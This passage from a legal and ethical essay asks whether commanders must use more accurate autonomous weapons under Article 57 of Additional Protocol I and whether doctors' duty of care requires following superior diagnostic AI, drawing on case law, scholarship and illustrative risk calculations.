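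The drafters chose this wording over a stricter version. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) recounts that one early draft said attackers "shall ensure" that they had properly identified their targets, and Britain objected that nobody could meet such an absolute duty. A commander who takes every practicable step and still kills a civilian has therefore not broken the rule. In the terms used for the Vincennes, commanders are legally judged on the evidence they had or could reasonably have obtained.

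The duty to cancel matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a shell. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that some attacks, such as a missile launch, can't be recalled once they begin, so the duty ends then. An autonomous weapon may search for hours before it fires, and Jensen thinks it must be able to call off an attack in response to its own sensors or outside information. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest programming in a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target. They think one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that the weapon might raise the limit for a tank in a large formation because such a tank is more dangerous. A human would set these values and be responsible for them.

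### The rule read in both directions

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argue that critics overlook how much the second duty already restricts these weapons. If a commander expects an autonomous weapon to cause more collateral damage than a human-controlled system, the law forbids using the autonomous weapon, as long as the human-controlled system is just as likely to succeed and does not put its operator at significant risk.

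They also use the same rule to argue against banning autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon might have better sensors than any crewed system, carry non-lethal arms, or make better decisions when events move very fast. If states banned it, an attacker could lawfully use the human-controlled system instead, as long as the expected harm was not excessive. Civilians would then be in more danger than if the autonomous weapon had been allowed.

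Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that autonomy might help by shortening the time between identifying a target and hitting it, which makes it less likely that the target has moved or that civilians have come near. They cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft reportedly could not act fast enough or stay overhead long enough to hit vehicles accurately in a city. But NATO solved that problem by asking for American drones, which people control, so the example shows the value of speed and endurance but is little evidence for removing the operator. Speed can also do harm if it leaves less time to work out what the target is.

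The argument against a ban works only against a total ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people, which would still allow a ship's anti-missile guns. To oppose this narrower ban, Schmitt and Thurnher would need to show that autonomous weapons aimed at people are sometimes the safest available. In 2013 they could say only that this was possible, because by their own account no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. They also compare the two weapons in a single attack, whereas Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, worries that autonomous weapons would make attacks more frequent, which could cancel any gain in safety.

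Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning implies that commanders must use an autonomous weapon when it is the safer choice, though they do not say so. They describe the second duty as requiring commanders to select the means likely to cause the least civilian harm without sacrificing military advantage, and nothing in that description favours a human operator. The duty would therefore forbid using a human-controlled weapon when an autonomous one is safer, just as it would forbid the reverse. Schmitt had come close to this conclusion in a 1998 article on the laws of war and unequal technology, where he suggested that states might one day be obliged to field the weapons that pose the least risk to civilians.

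This legal duty would be narrower than the moral duties that Riesen and MacIntosh defend. It applies only to weapons available to the attacker, and only when an attack is going to happen anyway. It does not support Riesen's claim that states must deploy weapons that merely match human performance, because the attacker may choose either when the expected harm to civilians is equal. Strawser bases the duty to use drones on the danger to soldiers, but under Article 57 that danger is mainly a reason why a precaution might not be feasible.

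The commander must also consider every feasible option, including an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor who can stop it. Article 57 favours keeping the supervisor if they would catch more errors than they introduced without slowing the weapon too much, and leaving them out if they would behave like the imperfect overseer in the example of the ten thousand cases.

The duty to verify supports a more modest duty to consult. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an attacker may not rely on an autonomous weapon alone if some other feasible source of information would measurably improve identification. The same should hold for an attacker who relies on human judgment alone. An officer who has a program that recognises vehicles better than people do, and who fires without checking its output, has hardly done everything feasible to verify the target. A duty to consult is easier to establish than a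 duty to hand over the decision, because the program only has to add useful information, not outperform the officer overall.

### Heyns and the source he cites

Heyns raised the possibility of a legal obligation in paragraph 65 of his report to the UN Human Rights Council. He wrote that if engineers could program autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war better than the human alternatives, "there could in fact be an obligation to use them". He compared this with the view of some human rights groups that armies should use "smart" bombs, where available, rather than less discriminating ones.

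Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly cite this as a concession, because the same report calls for national moratoria and suggests that using a weapon is unethical and unlawful if nobody can be held responsible for what it does. But the concession is small. Heyns made it in one conditional sentence and did not say how the obligation would weigh against the objections in the rest of the report. He also doubted that any single answer would cover all uses. He thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standards, while one that must tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. On these terms, an obligation would arise only in the first setting.

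Heyns cites page 14 of Herbach's *Into the Caves of Steel* (2012), an article on how Article 57 applies to robotic weapons, for the possible obligation. Schmitt and Thurnher quote page 19 of the same article, where Herbach seems to take the opposite view. He writes that the principle of precaution would require armies not to field autonomous combat robots, because nobody could gauge the prospects of avoiding or minimising civilian harm when working out what was feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher call this curious and reject both its factual and legal claims.

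The two citations are compatible if the obligation is conditional, because someone can believe both that armies would have to use a robot known to be safer and that nobody yet knows whether any robot is safer. The "would" in the quoted sentence also leaves it unclear whether Herbach meant the robots of 2012 or all robots. Either way, Heyns's footnote is poor evidence that Herbach thought armies should be using these weapons.

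Schmitt and Thurnher dismiss Herbach's reason for caution too quickly. The duty to minimise harm requires an estimate of the harm each weapon would cause. With a familiar bomb, a planner can look up how far the fragments fly. With a weapon that will choose its targets later, in a place the planner can't fully predict, the estimate depends on how the software handles situations that its testers may not have tried. Still, the evidence can improve, so this difficulty is a reason to keep an untested weapon out of use but not to reject one with a long record in similar conditions.

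### What happened with precision bombs

After the precision-guided bombs in Heyns's comparison proved successful in the Gulf War of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999, several legal scholars asked whether the law now required armies to use them. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, reports that most concluded it did not. One found that planners had to consider collateral damage more than ever but were not legally required to choose guided bombs. Another found nothing in the treaties that obliged the United States to use only guided weapons. A third, however, saw a customary rule emerging that would require them for attacks in cities.

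A rule of customary law exists only if states follow it widely and consistently and believe the law requires them to. Gross finds neither the practice nor the belief in the case of drones, and no treaty that imposes the duty instead. Using a precise weapon because it works well, or because civilian deaths bring bad publicity, does not show that a state feels legally bound to use it.

A blanket rule also had a practical problem, since the guided weapon is not always the safer one. Gross cites a study of helicopters attacking targets in dense urban areas. A laser-guided Hellfire missile needs the target to scatter laser light, but dust from earlier explosions can interfere with the laser, and a building with a lot of glass reflects the beam like a mirror. In those conditions the helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate. Where no civilians are present, the law does not require precision,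 because it would protect nobody.

Gross nevertheless argues that armies can have a duty to use drones under existing rules. Creating a new rule, by treaty or by custom, seems politically hopeless to him because so many people dislike drones, so he finds it more promising to interpret the existing requirement to take "feasible precautions". If a drone is available and would hit the target with less harm to civilians, then choosing a cruder weapon neglects a feasible precaution, even if the expected harm is not excessive. Gross would let the details of the duty emerge case by case, and doesn't expect criminal prosecutions while its scope is so uncertain.

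This way of arguing has an advantage over a rule that names a particular technology, because the weapon it requires can change with conditions, from the Hellfire on a clear day to the cannon in the dust. It also explains how the scholars who found no general duty to use guided bombs can be right even when a particular commander breaks the law by dropping an unguided one, because Article 57 applies to each attack separately.

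The precedent is weaker for autonomous weapons than Heyns's comparison suggests. A guidance system steers a bomb to a target that a person has chosen, so engineers can measure how much it improves accuracy in metres from the aim point. An autonomous weapon also selects the target, and engineers can't establish on a test range whether it would do that better than a person in a crowded town. Gross's reasoning about drones therefore applies to autonomous weapons only once someone has shown that they select targets at least as well as people do.

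### Heavier duties for richer armies

If the law required everyone to use drones, Gross notes, countries that could not afford them would have to give up fighting, even in self-defence, or, more likely, ignore the law. One solution, which the legal scholar Gabriella Blum examined in *On a Differential Law of War*, is to expect more of armies with more resources. Environmental and trade law already give richer countries heavier obligations, but the law of war has always applied the same rules to both sides, whatever their strength and whoever started the war. Blum thought states were unlikely to agree to openly unequal rules. She saw more room to take resources into account when applying standards such as proportionality, which already depend on context.

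If "feasible" means what is practicably possible, the same rule demands more of the richer side because it can do more. Suppose two armies attack similar buildings with unguided bombs, but only one of them has guided bombs. That army may have broken the law while the other has not, although the people in both buildings faced the same danger. Critics call this a double standard, but a single fixed standard seems worse, since it would either excuse the rich army or require the poor one to use guided bombs it doesn't have.

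A more serious difficulty is that a state can avoid the heavier duty by not buying the better weapon. Gross worries that a duty to use drones would encourage states to spend their money elsewhere. He asks whether the duty must then extend to developing and buying drones, or even to sharing them with countries that have none, but does not answer. Article 57 is hard to extend this way because it applies to people who plan or decide on an attack, and a ministry drawing up a peacetime budget does neither. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, nevertheless argues that the duty to verify obliges states to develop the means of gathering information, in proportion to their resources. Unless such an argument succeeds, the legal duty to use the more accurate decider binds a commander who has one but not a government that declines to acquire one.

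### Whether a machine may verify a target

All of this assumes that the law allows a machine to make targeting decisions. If Article 57 requires human judgment about each target, then using a fully autonomous weapon is unlawful, and there can be no duty to use it, however accurate it is.

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires a certain analysis, whether a human or a machine performs it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen would hold weapons that use machine learning to the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best humanly possible. If states accepted that standard and machines met it, an army that insisted on human targeting would struggle to defend that choice under Article 57, since a claim to human authority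 is not a military reason and not obviously a humanitarian one. But states have not accepted the standard, and Jensen acknowledges that Germany and Greece hold that the law already requires some human control over the selection of targets.

Jensen uses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show that pilots often judge very little. An F-16 pilot in bad weather bombs a target without seeing it, trusting the officers who approved the target and the computer that suggests when to release the bomb. Nobody thinks this is unlawful. But in this example, people other than the pilot verified that particular target. When an autonomous weapon finds a truck that nobody knew was there, no one has checked that truck.

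Jensen also reports an objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A system that learns from examples needs them to be correctly labeled, but legal terms such as "excessive" are deliberately vague so that commanders can exercise judgment and defend it afterwards. Developers can label pictures of tanks and buses, but they can't reliably label attacks as proportionate or disproportionate when experienced officers disagree. This also limits the duty to use the more accurate decider, because nobody can show that a machine is more accurate where there is no agreed right answer.

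The ICRC takes the opposite view from Jensen. According to Sari, it holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, and it suggested in a 2026 paper that the operator must finish verifying before activating the weapon. Sari, a law professor at Exeter, thinks that this timetable can't be right. He divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target and the wider situation
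- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective
- confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing the other three tasks were about

The duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, not the category it belongs to. Even if mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, the shape on the sensor may be a lorry. Courts have taken the same approach. When a UN tribunal tried Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav commander, for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. So if a weapon finds its own targets, some of the verification has to happen after the operator switches it on. The proportionality assessment has to come after that verification, because it presupposes a verified target.

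Combining Sari's reading with the ICRC's would make most autonomous targeting unlawful. Verification would have to continue until the weapon had found a particular object. By then no person would be involved, but only a person could make the legal part of the judgment. The ICRC's view of when verification must happen avoids this result by letting operators complete it in advance, which is plausible only where they know that every ship in a stretch of sea is a warship.

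Sari avoids the result by having people choose the criteria and build the target profile, while the machine can scan for and recognise objects that match it. This seems workable for rocket launchers, which are military objectives by nature. It works less well for people, because someone's legal status can change with what they do. A soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target, and Heyns doubted that robots could recognise surrender or tell when a fighter was too badly wounded to fight. Deciding whether a raised arm is a surrender takes more than matching a profile. The legal case for a duty is therefore stronger for weapons that attack equipment than for those that attack people.

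Even for equipment, someone has to decide how sure the machine must be, and governments disagree. Sari reports that Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, while Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. A human officer can apply any of these standards without stating a number, but a programmer probably has to choose one. Suppose a weapon fires on 100 objects, each with a 51% chance of being a lawful target. It meets the "more likely than not" test every time, yet hits about 49 objects that are not lawful targets. Raising the threshold to 95% would prevent most such mistakes but also let more lawful targets go. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required should depend on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do.

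### The negotiations in Geneva

States could settle much of this by treaty. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By June 2026, its chair had a draft describing them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Because a system must do all three to count, some governments fear that an army could escape the definition by having someone approve each target the machine proposes, even if that person approves everything without looking. This loophole would give armies a reason to add a human who makes the decision no more accurate.

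The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do next. Partway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

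For now, commanders have to work from Article 57 and their governments' interpretation of it. If a future treaty required a person to approve each target, a weapon that attacked without that approval would be unlawful, and a commander could not have a legal duty to use it even if it would kill fewer civilians. Anyone who thinks there is a moral duty to use the more precise weapon would have to count the additional civilian deaths as a reason against the treaty.

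## Whether a doctor's duty of care requires the more accurate machine

Judges review doctors' choices far more often than commanders' choices of weapon. Patients in the United States file more than 15,000 malpractice claims a year, and American courts have been deciding for about a century when a careful person must adopt a new device. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predict from these decisions in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, courts will treat using it as part of the standard of care.

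A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor fell below that standard, which lawyers call breach, and that the breach caused the injury. The prediction is about breach. Froomkin and colleagues use "better" to mean more accurate to a statistically significant degree. For simplicity, they assume that the machine makes fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, without making more of the other kind. Their main argument therefore does not cover the AI in the Singapore mammography study, which missed far fewer cancers but raised many more false alarms. They also assume that the machine replaces a consulting specialist, such as a radiologist, while another doctor still sees the patient.

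Froomkin and colleagues predict that a doctor who overrode a better machine would be taking a "terrible malpractice risk", so doctors would stop doing it and hospitals would have less reason to employ them. Partly because they fear the loss of medical skill, Froomkin and colleagues want to change the law so that the standard of care includes meaningful participation by a doctor. Their article supports the claim that existing law leads to a duty to use the machine, but not the claim that this would be good for patients in the long run.

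### When following custom is no defence

The prediction starts from a 1932 ruling about a tugboat, the T.J. Hooper, which missed storm warnings in 1928 because it was sailing the Atlantic without a working radio. Its owners could point out that most coastal tugs had no radio either. Judge Learned Hand ruled that this did not excuse them, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap, and some tugs already carried one.

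The case is a good precedent for a duty to consult the machine, because a captain who gets weather reports by radio still decides where to sail. A duty to follow the machine, or to replace the doctor with it, needs a further argument.

For most of the twentieth century, American courts did not apply Hand's rule to doctors. A doctor who followed customary practice was not negligent. In *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, Peters (2024) gives the two usual reasons, that jurors cannot judge medical questions and that the public can trust doctors to put patients before profit, but finds neither convincing. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Under a rule of custom, doctors who ignore a better machine are safe from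 liability as long as most of their colleagues ignore it too, while a doctor who adopts it early risks being held liable.

In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state held ophthalmologists negligent for failing to test a 32-year-old woman who went blind from glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease, but the court ruled that the doctors should have tested her anyway because the test was cheap. Critics reasonably objected to the total cost. If a test cost $10, finding one case would cost $250,000. That may be worth paying to save someone's sight, but not so obviously that a whole profession was careless to doubt it. No other court followed the decision directly.

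Courts more often changed the standard after doctors had begun to change their practice. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it would not treat failure to take an x-ray as negligence in itself. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim, and by 1961 the duty to x-ray injuries was well established. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders about a decade after the first clinical articles on them. An American Heart Association working group had endorsed them in 1988.

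Courts can also move too fast. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring during labour would halve deaths and brain damage among babies. Later studies undermined that claim, but juries kept finding against doctors, as Froomkin and colleagues recount. A legal duty to use a machine can outlast the evidence for it, and that is a reason to want good evidence before imposing the duty.

English courts defer more to doctors. In the Bolam case of 1957, a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors neither gave him a relaxant drug nor restrained him. He lost because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted that practice. In Bolitho (1997), a child had died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube. The House of Lords found for the defence but added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis. Berz notes that judges have since used Bolitho to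 scrutinise doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology, because even a small chance of serious harm can make that choice indefensible. A hospital could logically decline to use a well-tested AI because nobody has tried it on patients like its own, but not merely because its doctors have always read scans themselves.

### The American Law Institute's new standard

American law has been moving towards Hand's rule. By 2000, according to Peters, courts in twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected deference to custom, and courts in nine others had referred to what a reasonable physician would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, approved a restatement of malpractice law that also rejects deference to custom. Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts cite them often. Section 5, as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives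 Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, including the state of medical knowledge and the resources available where the doctor works.

This standard makes the predicted duty more likely but does not create it. Jurors may now find a doctor negligent even though most doctors do the same thing. But they would ordinarily need expert testimony that competent doctors would have used the machine, so its greater accuracy matters only insofar as the profession recognizes it. Peters, who advised the drafters, quotes their comment that common practice may fall short of what professionals themselves regard as competent. Custom would therefore not protect radiologists who admit that an AI is better but don't use it, though it would probably still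 protect those who honestly and competently doubt that the AI is better.

The change has also been slow to reach the courts. Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported decision applying the new standard by March 2025. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), which summarises an article in the medical journal JAMA, warns doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Berz (2026) likewise finds no general duty in England to follow an AI's recommendation.

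### The cost of a precaution

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, in United States v. Carroll Towing, Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. English courts do not use the formula, but Berz thinks it makes explicit a weighing of risks they already do.

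Suppose doctors miss 8 cancers per 1,000 patients without an AI tool and 5 with it. Each missed cancer causes a loss of 50,000, and the tool costs 10 per patient. The tool lowers each patient's risk of a missed cancer by 0.003, so the expected saving is 0.003 × 50,000 = 150 per patient. On these invented figures, going without the tool is clearly negligent. It would break even if it prevented only one missed cancer in every 5,000 patients.

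The calculation should also include false alarms. If each one costs 500 in further tests and worry, the tool would have to raise 280 more false alarms per 1,000 patients to cancel the net benefit of 140 per patient. Set-up costs could matter more. Berz reports that the National Health Service (NHS) lists 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. If installing and maintaining the tool costs 200,000 a year, a hospital group with 100,000 patients pays 2 per patient, but a clinic with 1,000 patients pays 200, more than the 150 the tool saves. Using the tool could then be part of reasonable care at the hospital group but not at the clinic.

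Froomkin and colleagues expect this gap to narrow, because a clinic can send its scans to a system that runs elsewhere. They compare AI with magnetic resonance imaging. A scanner can cost 3 million dollars, but that cost is spread over many patients, so doctors who fail to order a scan are often negligent.

### Patients whom the average hides

The AI could reduce misses from 8 to 5 while raising the risk for some patients. It might lower the risk of a missed cancer by 0.004 for 900 of the 1,000 patients and raise it by 0.006 for the other 100, perhaps because their scans look unlike the ones it was trained on.

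| | 900 patients | 100 patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a missed cancer without the AI | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Risk with the AI | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Expected misses without the AI | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Expected misses with the AI | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Expected gain per patient, before the tool's cost | 200 | −300 | 150 |

If we make one calculation for everyone, we should use the AI. But when we calculate separately for each group, we should use it for the 900 and must not use it for the 100, who would each pay 10 to become worse off. Berz objects that a duty based on overall accuracy would sacrifice the few for the many, which is true in this case.

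But someone who cares only about accuracy should object as well. If the hospital can tell who belongs to the smaller group, it can use the AI for the 900 and leave the 100 to the doctors. Expected misses then fall to 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, fewer than if it used the AI for everybody. The duty is to use whichever decider is more accurate for a given kind of case, and the two groups are different kinds of case.

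The situation is hard when nobody has noticed the smaller group. Imagine a trial in which doctors assess 10,000 patients and the AI assesses another 10,000. The researchers would expect the doctors to miss about 80 cases and the AI about 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the smaller group, they would expect the doctors to miss about 8 and the AI about 14, which chance could easily produce. So a trial large enough to establish that the AI is better overall could be far too small to show whom it harms. Until someone finds out, using the AI still looks like the best choice for each patient, but hospitals have a duty to the smaller group to try to identify it.

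Froomkin and colleagues foresee a lawsuit from a patient whose cancer the machine missed, arguing that a human doctor would have caught it. They doubt that a much better machine will often fail where people succeed, but admit that nobody can rule it out. Berz adds a duty to inform, because since the Montgomery case of 2015, British doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person would find significant. If a doctor knows that an AI performs worse for people like the patient, that may be such a risk. If nobody has tested the AI on such people and nobody knows of a problem, Berz thinks there may be nothing to disclose.

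### Following the more reliable diagnostician

A doctor could escape legal liability and still act wrongly. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that doctors have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of a superior AI. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt an expert's view, because the expert knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI surpasses the expert in every way the expert surpasses the general practitioner, the expert should defer to the AI for the same reason. This duty to follow the AI is pro tanto, because Bjerring and Busch allow that other considerations could override it. They mention that medicine may involve practical know-how that no engineer can build into a machine, and that patients may have a right to refuse AI.

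The comparison depends on the AI having as much information as the doctor. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal scans in which the AI's lead over specialists shrank considerably once the specialists could also see patients' histories and notes. That suggests the duty is stronger for a junior doctor who has only the scan than for a consultant who has treated the patient for years. Bjerring and Busch avoid this problem by assuming that future systems will have more information than any doctor. That assumption is reasonable for a philosophical argument, but a hospital that relies on the argument has to check whether the assumption holds for the product it bought.

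Bjerring and Busch also think the obligation conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. A doctor who relies on a system whose workings nobody can understand cannot tell the patient why it reached its answer. They aim to show that this conflict exists, and leave open whether the obligation or patient-centred medicine should take priority.

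Another reply, from Lange, is that the doctor should weigh the machine's answer together with other evidence. Opponents argue that if the machine has a better track record than the doctor, mixing in the doctor's own judgment will make decisions less accurate. Lange answers that a machine's general success can lead people to assume, wrongly, that its answer already reflects everything the doctor knows.

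In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the human and the machine disagreed 90 times, and the machine was right in 60 of them. A doctor who knows only that they disagree should think the machine is twice as likely to be right as wrong. To justify an override, the doctor needs a reason that is more than twice as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

Some reasons easily pass that test. Froomkin and colleagues describe a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care, where most of them survived. A doctor who knew this would be right to ignore the rating. The feeling that a scan looks normal does not pass, because the doctor will have the same feeling in many of the 60 cases where the machine has correctly detected something. So a doctor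 who treats the output as one piece of evidence among others still has a duty to follow it in most cases.

The same test helps with a tension in Froomkin and colleagues' account. They write that most doctors ethically should rely on a machine with a much better record, even if they believe their own diagnosis is superior. A footnote adds that a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in. But a doctor who prefers a conflicting diagnosis normally believes the machine is wrong. The two statements are consistent only if stepping in requires more than a belief, such as a specific reason like the one in the asthma case or a result that any competent doctor would see is absurd.

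### This doctor and this patient

Berz gives the fullest reply to the legal prediction, beginning with doubts about the evidence. Hospitals often lack good information about how often a system errs outside its test conditions, and Berz cites research in which models used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the regulator has already required proof that it is safe and works. Berz thinks the approval of medical AI does not yet offer comparable assurance.

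Berz's more ambitious claim is that even good evidence about averages would not show that a doctor was negligent for not deferring to an AI. Doctors differ in skill, so an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one. Berz argues that a patient would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for that patient and that doctor, which patients will rarely be able to do.

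The part about this doctor fits poorly with the law Berz describes elsewhere in the article. The standard of care is objective, so courts compare the defendant with an ordinarily competent doctor and make no allowance for below-average skill. Comparing the AI with the individual therefore helps only doctors who are better than the AI, and those doctors will struggle to know that they are. Suppose a radiologist misses 4 cancers per 1,000 scans and the AI misses 5. Over 2,000 scans, the radiologist would expect 8 misses and the AI 10, a difference far too small to distinguish skill from luck. If thin evidence is a reason to distrust the AI, it is a stronger reason for most doctors to doubt that they are more accurate.

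All medical evidence comes from people other than the patient being treated. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it worked in a trial is also applying an average to an individual. The average may not apply if the doctor knows of something that sets the patient apart, but otherwise the results for the most similar patients studied are the best guide.

Berz supports the demand for individual proof with cases such as XYZ v Schering, in which women claimed that contraceptive pills had injured their hearts and blood vessels. The court considered whether showing that the pills had doubled the risk would be enough. But that dispute was about causation, and a person can take an unreasonable risk even if no one can prove that it caused a particular injury.

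The difference matters in the example of the missed cancers. Suppose the AI would have caught 3 of the 8 cancers that doctors missed, and would have missed no others. Each of the 8 patients then has a 37.5% chance of being one whose cancer the AI would have caught. English courts require a patient to show that the AI would more likely than not have caught the cancer, so on the statistics alone all 8 would lose, even though the hospital was careless towards them all. Some American courts instead compensate patients for the lost chance itself, which the American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on malpractice covers in one of its sections.

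With AI there is often a better way to find out. If the hospital ran the program and the doctor ignored the result, the record shows what the program found. If nobody ran it, an expert can sometimes run it on the stored scan. Froomkin and colleagues warn that this works only with a copy of the system from that time, since developers keep updating these programs. Even so, a patient can hope for individual proof that the women in the Schering case could never have had. Berz's objection is therefore much weaker against a patient whose doctor overrode the AI than against one whose hospital never used it.

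### When a doctor must explain not using AI

Berz does not conclude that doctors may ignore AI as they please. The article sets out conditions under which they must use it:

- Regulators have approved the tool, and using it on this patient would be lawful.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has endorsed it after examining how well it works and what it costs.
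- Doctors can find out in advance what the tool is for, what data its developers trained it on, and where it performs badly.

Once these conditions hold, Berz expects doctors to use the tool by default, and a doctor who does not must explain why. Good reasons include the tool being unavailable, the patient falling outside the range of cases it was built for, or the patient refusing. Unease and bad anecdotes are not enough. A doctor who criticises the tool needs evidence, for instance that its training data were biased or did not match the hospital's patients.

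This arrangement builds on how English judges already treat clinical guidelines. A doctor who follows them has strong evidence of reasonable care, and one who departs from them without explanation risks a finding of negligence. The arrangement also spares doctors from evaluating software, which few could do well. It could apply to tools already in use, since the NHS uses AI to help read prostate scans and stroke patients' brain scans, and NICE has published guidance on the stroke software.

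American states that adopt the new restatement would treat guidelines differently. Healthcare Perspectives Blog explains that under section 6, a doctor can use an authoritative guideline to show that the care was adequate, but a patient cannot use one to show that it was inadequate. If a medical society recommended an AI, its guideline would protect doctors who used it. A patient suing a doctor who had not used it would still need an expert to testify that competent doctors do. Doctors in these states would therefore have a strong incentive to use the recommended AI before they had a duty to.

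Berz adds that a doctor can be required to follow the machine's answer only if the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave it. A heat map might show which part of the scan drove the result. The screen might also show how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data. Without such information, the doctor remains free to disagree. Doctors must keep using their own judgment even when they agree with the machine, because it can also be negligent to rely on an output that contradicts the clinical signs or to use the tool on patients it was not designed for.

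Berz wants a record of the AI's output and of how the doctor weighed it, whatever the doctor decides. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it should have kept. In a case about a seaman's hearing, the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required. A hospital that deletes an AI's warning after a doctor has dismissed it could face the same treatment.

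If doctor and machine still disagree in a serious case, Berz suggests bringing in another doctor. Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, describes a similar proposal by Kempt and Nagel, in which the AI gives a second opinion and another physician gives a third if the first two conflict. Like the tiebreaker in Berger and colleagues' experiments, this keeps the decision with people but stops the first doctor from simply overruling the machine.

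### Whether these conditions amount to a rejection

Berz presents the article as an argument against deriving legal duties from statistical superiority, but much of it reads better as an account of when the duty begins. The requirement of approval and endorsement determines who may declare a machine superior, and superiority still matters. NICE considers clinical effectiveness and cost, roughly the quantities in the Hand formula, so an institution with more expertise makes the calculation that Berz denies to the courts. The information doctors need in advance serves the same purpose, since they can use it to identify the patients for whom the machine is the more accurate decider.

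When an institution such as NICE decides whether doctors should use an AI, the argument for the duty applies to that institution, a consequence Berz does not pursue. If NICE had convincing evidence that an AI would prevent many missed cancers but left it unevaluated for five years, no doctor would be negligent for ignoring it, and patients would die in the meantime. A rule that binds only the person who decides each case does not cover the earlier and larger decisions of institutions, such as NICE's delay or a defence ministry's failure to buy the more precise weapon.

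The condition that doctors understand each answer is harder to reinterpret as a rule that serves only accuracy. It does help with accuracy, because a doctor who sees a heat map highlight a smudge outside the lung has reason to distrust the result. If that were its only purpose, a hospital could drop the condition wherever tests showed that explanations did not help doctors catch errors, and Berz concedes that explanations sometimes overwhelm doctors. But Berz also writes that responsibility must remain tied to reasoned human judgment, which sounds like a requirement that would stand even if it made diagnosis worse.

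Mishra's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that good medical care does not require such explanations. Many popular tools for explaining an AI's answer approximate the AI with a simpler model, so the explanation may not match the AI's actual reasoning. Hospitals could choose systems simple enough for people to follow, but these may be less accurate, especially with images. Mishra suggests that doctors can instead treat a disagreement with the machine much as they would one with a colleague, and decide how far to defer by considering how reliable they and the machine have each been.

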